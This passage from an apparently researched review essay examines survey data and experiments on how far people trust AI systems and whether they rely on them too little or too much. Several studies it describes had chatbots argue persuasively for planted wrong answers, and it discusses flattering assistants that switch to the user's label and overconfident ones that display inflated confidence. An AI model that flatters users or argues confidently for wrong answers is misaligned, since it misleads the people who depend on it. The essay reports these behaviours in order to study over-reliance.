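| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | – | 43% | 33% |
| View AI tools favourably | over 70% | over 70% | 60% |

This pattern is hard to explain if rising trust drove adoption. But the fall in trust may be smaller than it looks. The 2025 trust question had 33,244 answers, although only about 26,400 respondents had said they used AI, so many non-users must have answered it. Non-users probably trust AI less than users do, so if Stack Overflow put the 2024 question mainly to users, some of the fall would come from the change in who answered.

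The figures also come from a new set of volunteers each year, so they can't show whether people who trusted AI in 2024 stopped trusting it or whether more sceptics took part in 2025. Programmers may also have trusted AI less because they had started using it on harder problems, where it failed more often. In that case, increased use would have lowered trust.

The newest survey seems at first to reverse the trend. Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses and reports that 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. (Its own 2025 results give 33%.) But the two questions had different answers to choose from. In 2025, people chose a point on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026, they chose a description of when they trusted AI:

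| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who picked the most popular answer. Even a programmer who thinks AI is usually wrong could truthfully pick it, because she accepts code once she has checked it. She does not trust AI by Ferrario and colleagues' definition of trust, which is relying on a system with little supervision. Excluding the people who picked that answer, the figure is 39%, not far from the 33% of 2025.

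The respondents also differed. Only 0.5% chose the answer for people who were unsure or didn't use AI, whereas 21.5% of those who answered the 2025 question on use were not users. Fewer than half of the people who took part in 2026 answered the trust question. The jump from 31% to 87% is therefore not evidence that programmers came to trust AI more between the two surveys. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow also changed its question on use in 2026 and stopped asking whether people were developers by profession, so that series has a break too.

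The 2026 answers give more detail about the conditions people attach to trust. Nearly half mention checking, and only one programmer in fifteen trusts AI with important decisions. The way programmers use AI is consistent with these answers. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Errors in familiar code are fairly easy to spot and need never be seen outside the team, while an error in a live system can reach every customer.

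### Whether trust or use comes first

People who use AI more tend to like it more. In the 2026 survey, Stack Overflow found that 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. A one-time survey can't show whether the use or the approval came first. People may have come to like AI by using it, or those who were disappointed may have started using it less.

Countries show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) plots trust in AI in 2025 against the share of workers who intentionally use it. India and Nigeria rank highest on both, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are low on both. Again, the direction of causation is unclear. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with survey statements of any kind, which would raise their trust scores regardless of how they use AI. A better test would be whether use grew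 faster in the countries where trust had risen most the year before.

A third factor, such as having a good job, may raise both trust and use. A good job may give a person more tasks that suit AI, better tools and more optimism about technology. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports from Gallup's polling that American employees who use AI are more likely to have good-quality jobs already. Lazer and colleagues likewise found that the time people saved with AI rose steeply with education, income and seniority.

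A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 100 people have good jobs, and 60% of them use AI and 60% trust it. Another 100 have worse jobs, and 20% of them use AI and 20% trust it. Within each group, users and non-users are equally likely to trust AI. So 36 of the 60 users with good jobs trust it, as do 4 of the 20 users with worse jobs, which makes half of all 80 users. Of the 120 non-users, 40 trust it, or a third. A pollster who compared users with non-users would find a large difference in trust, although trust had no effect on anyone's decision to use AI.

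In the survey of programmers, 55.5% of those with one to five years' experience used AI daily in 2025, compared with 47.3% of those with more than ten. The more experienced group also trusted AI slightly less, but moving about four people in every hundred from one answer on trust to another would make the two groups' answers identical. If people who give the same answer are equally likely to use AI daily whatever their experience, differences in trust could account for at most about half of the eight-point gap. The comparison account offers another explanation, since experienced programmers have more reason to be confident in their own work.

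Managers also seem to affect how much employees use AI. Gallup found that employees whose managers actively supported AI were nearly twice as likely to use it frequently. A supportive manager may persuade people that AI is reliable, but can also give them time to learn it or reassure them that they won't be blamed for its mistakes. Access alone appears to have less effect. Gallup reported that the share of employees who said their organisation had introduced AI rose from 41% to 47% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the share who used it themselves rose only from 50% to 52%. Some employees may already have been using AI before their organisation introduced it.

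Firms' plans to use AI predict their actual use fairly well. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a US government working paper described by TechInformed (2026). Firms were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. These results support the link from intention to use in the acceptance models, but only for businesses as a whole, since the firms that planned to adopt AI may not be the same ones that did. The results also don't show why firms intended to use AI.

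To establish the order of events, researchers need repeated answers from the same people, as in Ehrhardt's panel.

### Whether trust limits what people hand over

This evidence has three possible interpretations. Trust may be unnecessary for adoption. People may need only enough trust to try AI on something unimportant. Or trust may have little effect on whether people use AI but a large effect on how much they delegate to it.

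Programmers who distrust AI output and use it anyway are the best evidence that adoption doesn't require trust, but the strength of that evidence depends on the definition of trust. A programmer who expects a third of the code to be wrong may still expect AI to save her an hour. She distrusts its accuracy, but under Lee and See's definition she trusts it to some extent, because she thinks it will help her reach her goal. Such programmers show that people can adopt an AI system without believing it is accurate.

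The same survey is compatible with a low threshold of trust for using AI. In 2025, 19.6% of programmers highly distrusted AI output and 21.5% didn't use AI. Everyone who highly distrusted it may have avoided it, while nearly everyone else used it. But the totals don't show whether the programmers who highly distrusted AI were the ones who didn't use it, and the two figures may be close by coincidence.

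The idea that trust limits how deeply people delegate to AI fits the widest range of evidence. Programmers give AI familiar code and keep it away from live systems. In 2025, 29% of them had no plans to use AI for writing code, but 59% had none for committing and reviewing it, and 76% had none for deployment and monitoring. Businesses also use AI narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist with tasks. People seem to limit their use of AI for news in a similar way. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, a survey in six countries, found that trust in AI search answers was moderate and conditional, and that only 6% of people used AI to get news, up from 3% a year before.

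Yet people may delegate less to AI for reasons other than distrust. In the 2025 survey, 28% of programmers agreed that their company's rules did not allow them to use AI agents, and 53% agreed that cost was a barrier. The survey also found that 40% rated the tools bad or very poor at complex tasks. Someone who doesn't delegate a task because the system does it badly is judging correctly, and trusting the system more would not be an improvement. People who rarely ask a chatbot for the news may already be happy with another source, such as a newspaper.

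Gallup's later *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) also provides limited evidence of how much people delegate. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort. They may have delegated the drafting while still making the judgements themselves. They may also have put the effort they saved into checking.

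Prashanth Chandrasekar, the chief executive of Stack Overflow, believes that a lack of trust is holding AI back. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, he says that adoption "has moved faster than confidence" and that the gap affects how quickly AI can scale. The first claim matches his company's surveys. The second may be right about agents and live systems, but the surveys don't test it, and his company sells data that it advertises as a way to make AI more trustworthy.

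Trust most likely matters little when people first try AI and more when they hand over important work to it. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the tasks people keep for themselves are also the ones where mistakes do the most harm and are hardest to catch.

### Data that could decide between the readings

Each reading makes different predictions about the same people.

| If this is true | AI use among people who strongly distrust it | What people hand over |
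|---|---|---|
| Trust is unnecessary | As common as among others | Unrelated to trust, when tasks are equally risky and easy to check |
| People need a little trust to try AI | Much rarer than among others | Unrelated to trust once they have that little |
| Trust limits how much people delegate | About as common as among others | More tasks, and riskier ones, as trust rises |

The last two could both be true, if people need a little trust to start and more to go further.

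Researchers could begin with Stack Overflow's survey data. Our World in Data notes that the company publishes each respondent's answers, without names. About 6,500 people in the 2025 survey highly distrusted AI output. If around 79% of them used AI, like respondents in general, trust would look unnecessary even for a first trial. If only 20% did, it would look much more likely that people need some minimum level of trust before trying AI. The data could also show whether, among programmers with similar experience and company rules, those who trust AI more also use agents more, but not whether the trust or the use came first.

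Usage logs from coding agents could directly measure how much freedom people give them. A programmer can make an agent ask permission before each action or let it work unsupervised, and the log records which she chose, how long the agent ran and when she stopped it. If people grant an agent more freedom after months of use, they may have learned to trust it, or they may have become quicker at spotting its mistakes, or its maker may have released a better version.

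People who quit can also distort the average. Suppose 50 programmers let an agent run unsupervised in 40% of their sessions, and another 50 do so in 10%. The average is 25%. If half of the cautious group quit, the average among those who remain rises to 30%, although nobody has changed their habits. To avoid this distortion, researchers would have to compare each person with herself, as Ehrhardt did.

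Researchers would also need to count interruptions. A programmer who stops approving every action but watches the screen and often steps in has changed how she supervises the agent, but may not trust it any more than before. Asking a short question about trust before some sessions would help distinguish a change in trust from a change in supervision. If people gave the agent more freedom in the weeks after their trust rose, while using the same version for the same kind of work, a lack of trust had probably held them back. If they did so as soon as they could easily undo its changes, with no rise in trust, the potential harm from a mistake was more likely the obstacle.

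## Do people rely on AI too little or too much?

People can rely on AI too little, as when a programmer wastes time approving every action of a reliable coding agent, or too much, as when she lets an unreliable agent run unsupervised and may pass its mistakes on to customers. In the 2010s, psychologists who studied algorithms worried mainly about the first problem, because people seemed to reject good advice when it came from a machine. Studies of language models have since found that many people accept wrong answers. Both findings hold up fairly well. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different decisions and from treating a preference for human advice as always a mistake.

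### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

By 2015, decades of research had shown that statistical formulas usually predict people's health and behaviour better than human experts do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) investigates why people often choose the human forecaster anyway.

In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done on their course. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same application data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, others made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

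In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, including in one study where the alternative was another person's predictions. People who saw both sets of predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them, across the paper's five studies, had watched it do better than the human. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the human's errors had no consistent effect on confidence in the human.

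Dietvorst and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*. People who had expected more of the model were right to think less of it after seeing it perform, because the business-school predictions were hard and it came within five percentiles only about 18% of the time. Their mistake was to choose their own predictions instead, which came that close only about 14% of the time. Choosing the model would have earned them an average of 40 cents more over ten predictions. The model's advantage was larger in another task, ranking American states by airline traffic. People's errors there were nearly twice the size of the model's, but seeing it perform still made them less willing to use it.

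Self-confidence also mattered. In the second study, some participants had to come within 20 percentiles, instead of five, to earn the bonus. The easier target made them more confident in their own predictions (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67) but had no clear effect on their confidence in the model. These participants chose the model less often, as the comparison account predicts.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference, for advice from algorithms over advice from people. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from other people, and some that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought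 it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people, where 1 means adopting it fully.

The preference also appeared when people predicted where songs would place in the charts (0.37 and 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

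The two papers are compatible. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups hadn't seen the model make one either, and they preferred it or were indifferent. It also matters whether people are comparing the algorithm with themselves or with someone else. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past performance, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

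People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had combined the guesses of 314 other people. A participant's own guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314, so the advice deserved a weight close to 1, but participants gave it only 0.34. Other participants received advice from a single person and gave it a weight of 0.24, when it deserved about 0.5. The shortfall was therefore larger for the algorithm, even though its advice received more weight.

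Under-reliance was worse among experts in a study by Logg and colleagues, which compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals in American national security, most of them government employees or contractors. The professionals gave less weight to advice from both algorithms and people, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy comparison covers only three events, and the groups differed in more than expertise, since nearly all the professionals were men.

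### How large the reluctance is

Three meta-analyses published in 2025 combine the many experiments that followed. All three compare how people respond to AI with how they respond to a human in the same role.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average Cohen's d of −0.21, meaning that responses to AI were 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses to humans. Suppose one group of people rates a doctor's advice on a seven-point scale and another group rates the same advice from an AI system. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the AI's average would be about 0.3 points lower. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person judging the doctor would give the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

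Zehnle and colleagues found that even this small reluctance had almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially for judgments of competence and performance. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so some of it may come from asking people to imagine situations they have never faced.

*From Tools to Agents* found a slightly smaller average reluctance, at −0.15 across 287 effect sizes. The middle half of the results ran from about −0.43 to 0.26, so many studies found a preference for AI. Acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year. At that pace, the average reluctance would disappear in seven or eight years.

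Acceptance of AI varied with the conditions. With other factors held equal, it was 0.34 lower when the AI acted with little or no human intervention than when it gave advice. It was also lower for moral decisions and private information. Acceptance was 0.36 higher when people earned extra for doing well. People therefore seem more reluctant to let AI act for them than to take its advice.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) offers an explanation for the variation, based on a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies. Independent coders rated 93 situations on whether AI seemed more capable than a human and whether the task seemed to call for personal treatment. People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasting as an example of such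 a task. By contrast, AI can match doctors at diagnosing skin cancer, but patients want someone to consider their own case.

One version of the analysis divided the situations at the median rating on each scale. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.70 | −0.40 |

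The explanation is plausible but leaves a lot of variation unexplained. Even in the favourable group, 80% of new results are likely to fall between −0.26 and 0.66. The articles date from 2000 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about current language models. If people now think AI is more capable, many impersonal tasks may have moved from the bottom row of the table to the top.

The meta-analyses give conflicting results on robots. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), an account of Qin and colleagues' work, reports that people favoured AI more when it was a physical robot than when it was an algorithm, but Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. Zehnle's team studied consumers specifically, which may explain the difference, but a company choosing between a robot and an app could not rely on either result.

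A negative d also doesn't show that people rely on AI too little. If an AI system is worse than a doctor at some task, patients are right to prefer the doctor. A preference counts as under-reliance only if it leads people to reject output that was correct, or at least better than what they used instead. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments meet that test because the model was more accurate, but an average across good and bad systems doesn't.

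### Accepting wrong answers

Researchers studying aviation and other automated work identified the opposite error decades ago and called it *automation bias*. It has two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks a dangerous clause because the AI system left it out of its summary. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when the analyst has a harmless clause removed because the system marked it as dangerous.

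Language models make errors of commission easier to study because they can answer almost any question and give reasons for the answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

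People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with access were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

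The 79.8% overstates the harm done by the wrong advice, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People working alone answered wrong more than half the time. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of that harm.

Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a short test of reasoning ability had about three-quarters lower odds of following a wrong answer, while those with similarly higher trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds. However, participants rated their trust after using the chatbot, so the rating may partly reflect how much they had just relied on it. In a later experiment with 450 people, half received immediate feedback and 20 cents for each right answer. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to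 42%, which means people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they received.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from an assistant's track record. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, the wrong answer every time or, in some experiments, a mix of the two. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how far students still followed it.

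In the third experiment, with 420 participants, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued against that answer. Some students received a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and half of all students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many gave up their right answer.

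| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive (48%) as one that had been right four times (38%). The difference could be chance, but students showed no sign of having learned to doubt the bad assistant. With feedback, they learned quickly. Conversation was also much more persuasive than a hint (42% overall compared with 17%), so people were responding to arguments as well as to the fact that an AI system had given an answer.

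The 67% figure suggests that well-calibrated trust may not prevent over-reliance, because a person can respond reasonably to the evidence and still accept a wrong answer. Those students had seen the assistant answer all four earlier questions correctly, including two that they had confidently got wrong themselves. They had good reason to take its next argument seriously, but the researchers had deliberately made that argument false.

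Students switched to the assistant's answer far more often when they were less sure of their own. On the last question of the second experiment, which gave no feedback, their initial confidence averaged only 23%, and about nine in ten switched regardless of the assistant's record. That much switching is less worrying because they were close to guessing and the assistant was right about half the time. Across all the questions on which the assistant disagreed with them, each extra 10 points of initial confidence lowered the odds of switching by about a quarter. Knowing a subject well therefore seems to offer some protection, although the participants were students, not experts.

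Students in the second experiment rated the assistant that had always been wrong as making more errors than the one that had always been right (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. A questionnaire would have shown a difference in opinion that had no effect on their final decisions.

The effect may also be specific to AI. In a fourth experiment with feedback, a good record increased reliance on language models more than on human advisers. Participants followed the models 83% of the time and the humans 65% of the time.

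People can also accept a wrong answer from an AI when they could have said they didn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that a language model would probably get wrong, and always let people answer "I don't know".

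In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% while raising average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Adding 10 cents for each right answer and deducting the same for each wrong one raised accuracy with AI to 17%. The effect persisted when the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it, and with no money at stake, they declined to answer only 1% of the questions.

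Marcoccia and colleagues chose bad advice so that nobody could explain the result as sensible reliance on a good tool, but the participants did not know the advice was bad. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, anyone who thinks the AI is right more than half the time should answer. Someone whose chatbot had usually been right about films could reasonably have expected it to be right here too. Some of the more advanced models the researchers tried did get most of the questions right.

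How many of these people over-relied on AI depends on the definition. The usual definition, accepting wrong output, counts all of them. Irlenbusch uses a narrower one, under which people over-rely if they follow AI *despite evidence* that it is unreliable or otherwise deficient. By that standard, the film experiments show much less over-reliance, but the students in Jones and colleagues' study who followed a bad assistant after seeing its errors clearly qualify. Far fewer students followed the assistant after seeing its errors than followed it without feedback.

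### Why people can do both

Choosing a source and judging an answer are different decisions. Suppose our analyst once saw the AI system leave a termination clause out of a summary. When her firm asks whether she wants the system or a junior colleague to summarise the next contract, she picks the colleague, because she remembers the mistake and refusing the system takes no effort. A month later, the firm's software starts attaching an AI summary to every contract. Now she can reject the summary only by finding something wrong with it, which means reading ninety pages. She accepts it, even though her opinion of the system hasn't changed.

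People in Shaw and Nave's experiment consulted the chatbot too little, but relied on its answers too much once they saw them. They didn't open it on nearly half of the problems, and when they did open it, they accepted most of its answers. On problems where the chatbot was right, they solved 71.0%, but could have solved all of them by copying its answers. If people who didn't ask did about as well as those who worked alone, not asking accounted for roughly 25 of the 29 percentage points they missed. On problems where the chatbot was wrong, most of the harm came from believing it.

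People had no way of knowing which problems the AI would get right, so some of these losses were unavoidable. But the pattern explains how an experiment can find aversion to AI when people choose a source, while another finds excessive acceptance when they judge answers.

Studies also differ in whether people see the AI's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed the true result after every prediction, so people could not miss the model's failures. In most experiments with language models, people have to find the errors themselves, and the model gives a fluent argument for each one. The evidence for this explanation is stronger, because Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random and found that it changed how people used the assistant's record. Reliance on the AI started high and fell only when people learned that it had been wrong. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people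 were willing to use the model until they saw it make mistakes.

Neither explanation fits the national security professionals, who saw the algorithm's advice on the screen, had no feedback about its errors, and still largely ignored it. They may have trusted their own judgement too much. People in such jobs may also refuse advice because they want control or expect to take the blame.

### Whether people and AI do better together

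Measuring whether people end up with better answers is more useful than counting how often they accept advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do worse when the AI was stronger and better when the human was. The losses came mainly from decision tasks, and results were more promising for tasks that involved creating content.

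In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people with AI advice did worse than the AI would have done by itself. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so accepting all its advice would have been correct that often. Instead, people rejected correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and accepted incorrect advice on 15.3%. They responded correctly to the advice on the remaining 63.9%.

These figures can support either side of the argument. People accepted about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected about 28% of the right advice, which makes over-reliance look like the main problem. But right advice was three times as common, so they lost more answers by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice.

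In Shaw and Nave's results, people working with a chatbot did slightly better than either did alone. With a chatbot that was right about half the time, people solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% alone and about 50% for the chatbot. If people used every chatbot in the same way, any chatbot that was right on more than about 36% of problems would improve their results. People could therefore accept four out of five of the chatbot's wrong answers and still do better overall, because they accepted an even larger share of its right ones.

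People rely on AI too much or too little because they have to decide what to do with its advice. Berger and colleagues propose removing that decision by having the person and the AI answer without seeing each other's answers, then combining the two with a rule. They report that this improves accuracy. It also protects the person's answer from a persuasive but mistaken argument by the AI. But it saves the person no work, because she still has to answer every question herself. It therefore suits a second opinion on a medical scan better than a summary of a contract she hoped not to read.

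### Measuring both errors at work

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong. Shaw and Nave made it wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues made it wrong almost always. Such experiments can show how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how often they accept one in everyday use, because that also depends on how often the AI errs on the tasks people give it.

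Suppose a law firm's system labels 1,000 clauses and gets 950 right. Its lawyers reject 4% of the right labels and accept 70% of the wrong ones. They have then rejected 38 right labels and accepted 35 wrong ones, so the two errors are about equally common, although the rates alone make over-reliance look like nearly the whole problem. If redoing a correct label wastes $20 of a lawyer's time and a wrong label costs the firm $100 on average, the rejections cost $760 and the acceptances $3,500. The balance would be different if the system were less accurate or the lawyers' time cost more.

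Researchers could measure over- and under-reliance in real work by taking a random sample of finished tasks. Independent experts would grade both the AI's output and the person's final work, without knowing which was which. The sample would also need to include tasks people did without AI, which researchers could then run through the system to see how often it would have done better. Usage logs alone would miss this kind of under-reliance because they only record tasks where someone used the AI.

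The experts' verdicts would have to stay secret until the study ended, since telling people about the system's errors changes how they use it. Tasks on which the experts disagreed would need to be handled separately.

A firm could also test why people make each error. It could randomly assign staff to two groups, one that chooses between the AI system and a colleague before seeing any work, and one that sees the system's work and then accepts or rejects it. Half of each group would learn afterwards whether the system had been right. If the effort of checking explains most over-reliance, people who see the finished work should rely on the system more often than those who choose beforehand, even when both groups know its record equally well. If unnoticed errors explain most of it, reliance should differ mainly between people who get feedback and people who don't.

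## Can trust be brought into line with reliability?

A law firm might find that its lawyers accept 70% of the wrong labels an AI system gives to clauses. It could warn the lawyers to be careful, attach an explanation to each label, or make the lawyers label every clause themselves before they see the system's label. Any of these might reduce that share, but the firm may be no better off if the lawyers also reject more of the right labels.

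A simple check of whether trust matches reliability is the gap between the share of right advice a person follows and the share of wrong advice they follow. The trainee followed 75% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, a gap of 25 percentage points. A warning that lowered those shares to 60% and 35% would make him more cautious but leave the gap unchanged. Many remedies that researchers have tried move both shares in the same direction.

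### Confidence, warmth and flattery

A system that displays its confidence can help people decide which answers to follow, if the figures are accurate. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) built two simulated assistants that answered two-option school science questions and displayed confidence between 50% and 95%. When the calibrated assistant displayed 80% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time, while the overconfident one was right only about 70% of the time.

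People working alone got 67% of the questions right. Suppose someone with that accuracy follows the calibrated assistant whenever its confidence is above 67% and otherwise keeps her own answer. If she finds all the questions equally hard, she should get about 76% right, more than either she or the assistant would alone. With the overconfident assistant, the same rule gives her only about 69%.

The overconfident assistant produced more moments of low trust, but it was also less accurate overall (64%, compared with 71%), so participants may have been reacting to its errors rather than its inflated confidence figures. They learned the right answer after every question, and without that feedback they would have had little way of noticing either the errors or the overconfidence.

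Fluent writing is a much poorer guide than an accurate percentage, because a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. People seem to be influenced by it anyway. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes work by Anderl and colleagues (2024) in which people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in it, when it was presented in a conversation rather than as static text. In another study the paper cites, people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several said they relied on it because its answers "sounded reasonable".

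Yazan and colleagues' own experiment tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth. They gave 199 people six four-option factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside every question and was right half the time. Some participants saw the answers in a neutral style, while the others saw the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to say more. Participants could search the web or use other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

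The researchers report that people agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. They treat this as the important finding because the effect on agreement with right answers fell just short of statistical significance, but the two effects were almost the same size. The table shows how much several factors multiplied the odds of agreeing with the chatbot. Its last three rows compare people one standard deviation apart.

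| | When the chatbot was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warm style instead of neutral | × 1.9 | × 2.1 |
| More trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
| Thinks the question is harder for a chatbot | × 0.2 | × 0.2 |
| Knows more about chatbots | × 0.9 | × 0.9 |

Someone who would otherwise agree with a chatbot half the time would agree with the warm one about two-thirds of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Warmth therefore seems to make people more willing to accept answers without changing how well they tell right ones from wrong ones. Trust had a similar effect. It raised people's accuracy when the chatbot was right and lowered it when the chatbot was wrong, so it had almost no net effect. Even when people guessed which questions would be hard for a chatbot, their guesses led them to reject right and wrong answers alike.

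When the chatbot was wrong, its warmth had no clear effect on people's accuracy, even though people agreed more with a warmer chatbot. This can happen because, with four answers to choose from, someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. People who knew more about chatbots were more likely to find the right answer, but they were not clearly better at rejecting the chatbot's wrong ones.

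Warmth also had no clear effect on whether people checked the answers, though the estimate was imprecise. Checking depended much more on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open them. However, the researchers asked about trust after the task, so finding no reason to check may have led people to give higher ratings.

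Opening more websites did not make people more accurate, but this may not be true of checking in general. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, because current models answered most of the easier ones correctly. People who made more use of other AI systems got more answers right. But they did no better on the questions where they consulted more systems than usual, so they may simply have been better at the task.

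Flattery causes a different problem by making a system's agreement weaker evidence that a label is right. Srinivasan and Thomason name flattering language as one way that language models lead people to rely on them wrongly. Suppose the trainee tells the system his own label before asking for its opinion. If the system ignores his label, the two agree on 62 clauses in 100, and 56 of those labels are right, or about 90%. Now suppose a flattering system switches to his label on half of their disagreements, regardless of who was right. They agree on 81 clauses, but only 63 of those labels are right, or 78%. The system's own accuracy also falls from 80% to 75%. He can avoid this by asking for its label before giving his own.

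### Explanations

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would help people trust the right answers. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between an AI system's explainability and people's trust in it. Their summary calls this correlation moderate, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper and accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied a good deal between studies.

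A larger correlation would not have shown that explanations improve reliance. Of the 90 studies, 60 measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. If explanations made every answer more convincing, right or wrong, trust would go up and people would accept more mistakes. Atf and Lewis quote computer scientists who argue that understanding a model may lead people to distrust it, and that the point of making it understandable is to let them find out whether trust or distrust is justified.

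In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice errors. They asked 218 people to rate the suitability of six job applicants, using each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also received an explanation of each score.

The researchers expected explanations to help participants spot inaccurate scores. Someone who learned what a score was based on could check it against the CV, see that the two didn't match and correct the score. Participants did depart further from the inaccurate scores than from the accurate ones, so they noticed something was wrong. But those who received explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who received none. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate, so in this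 case they made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

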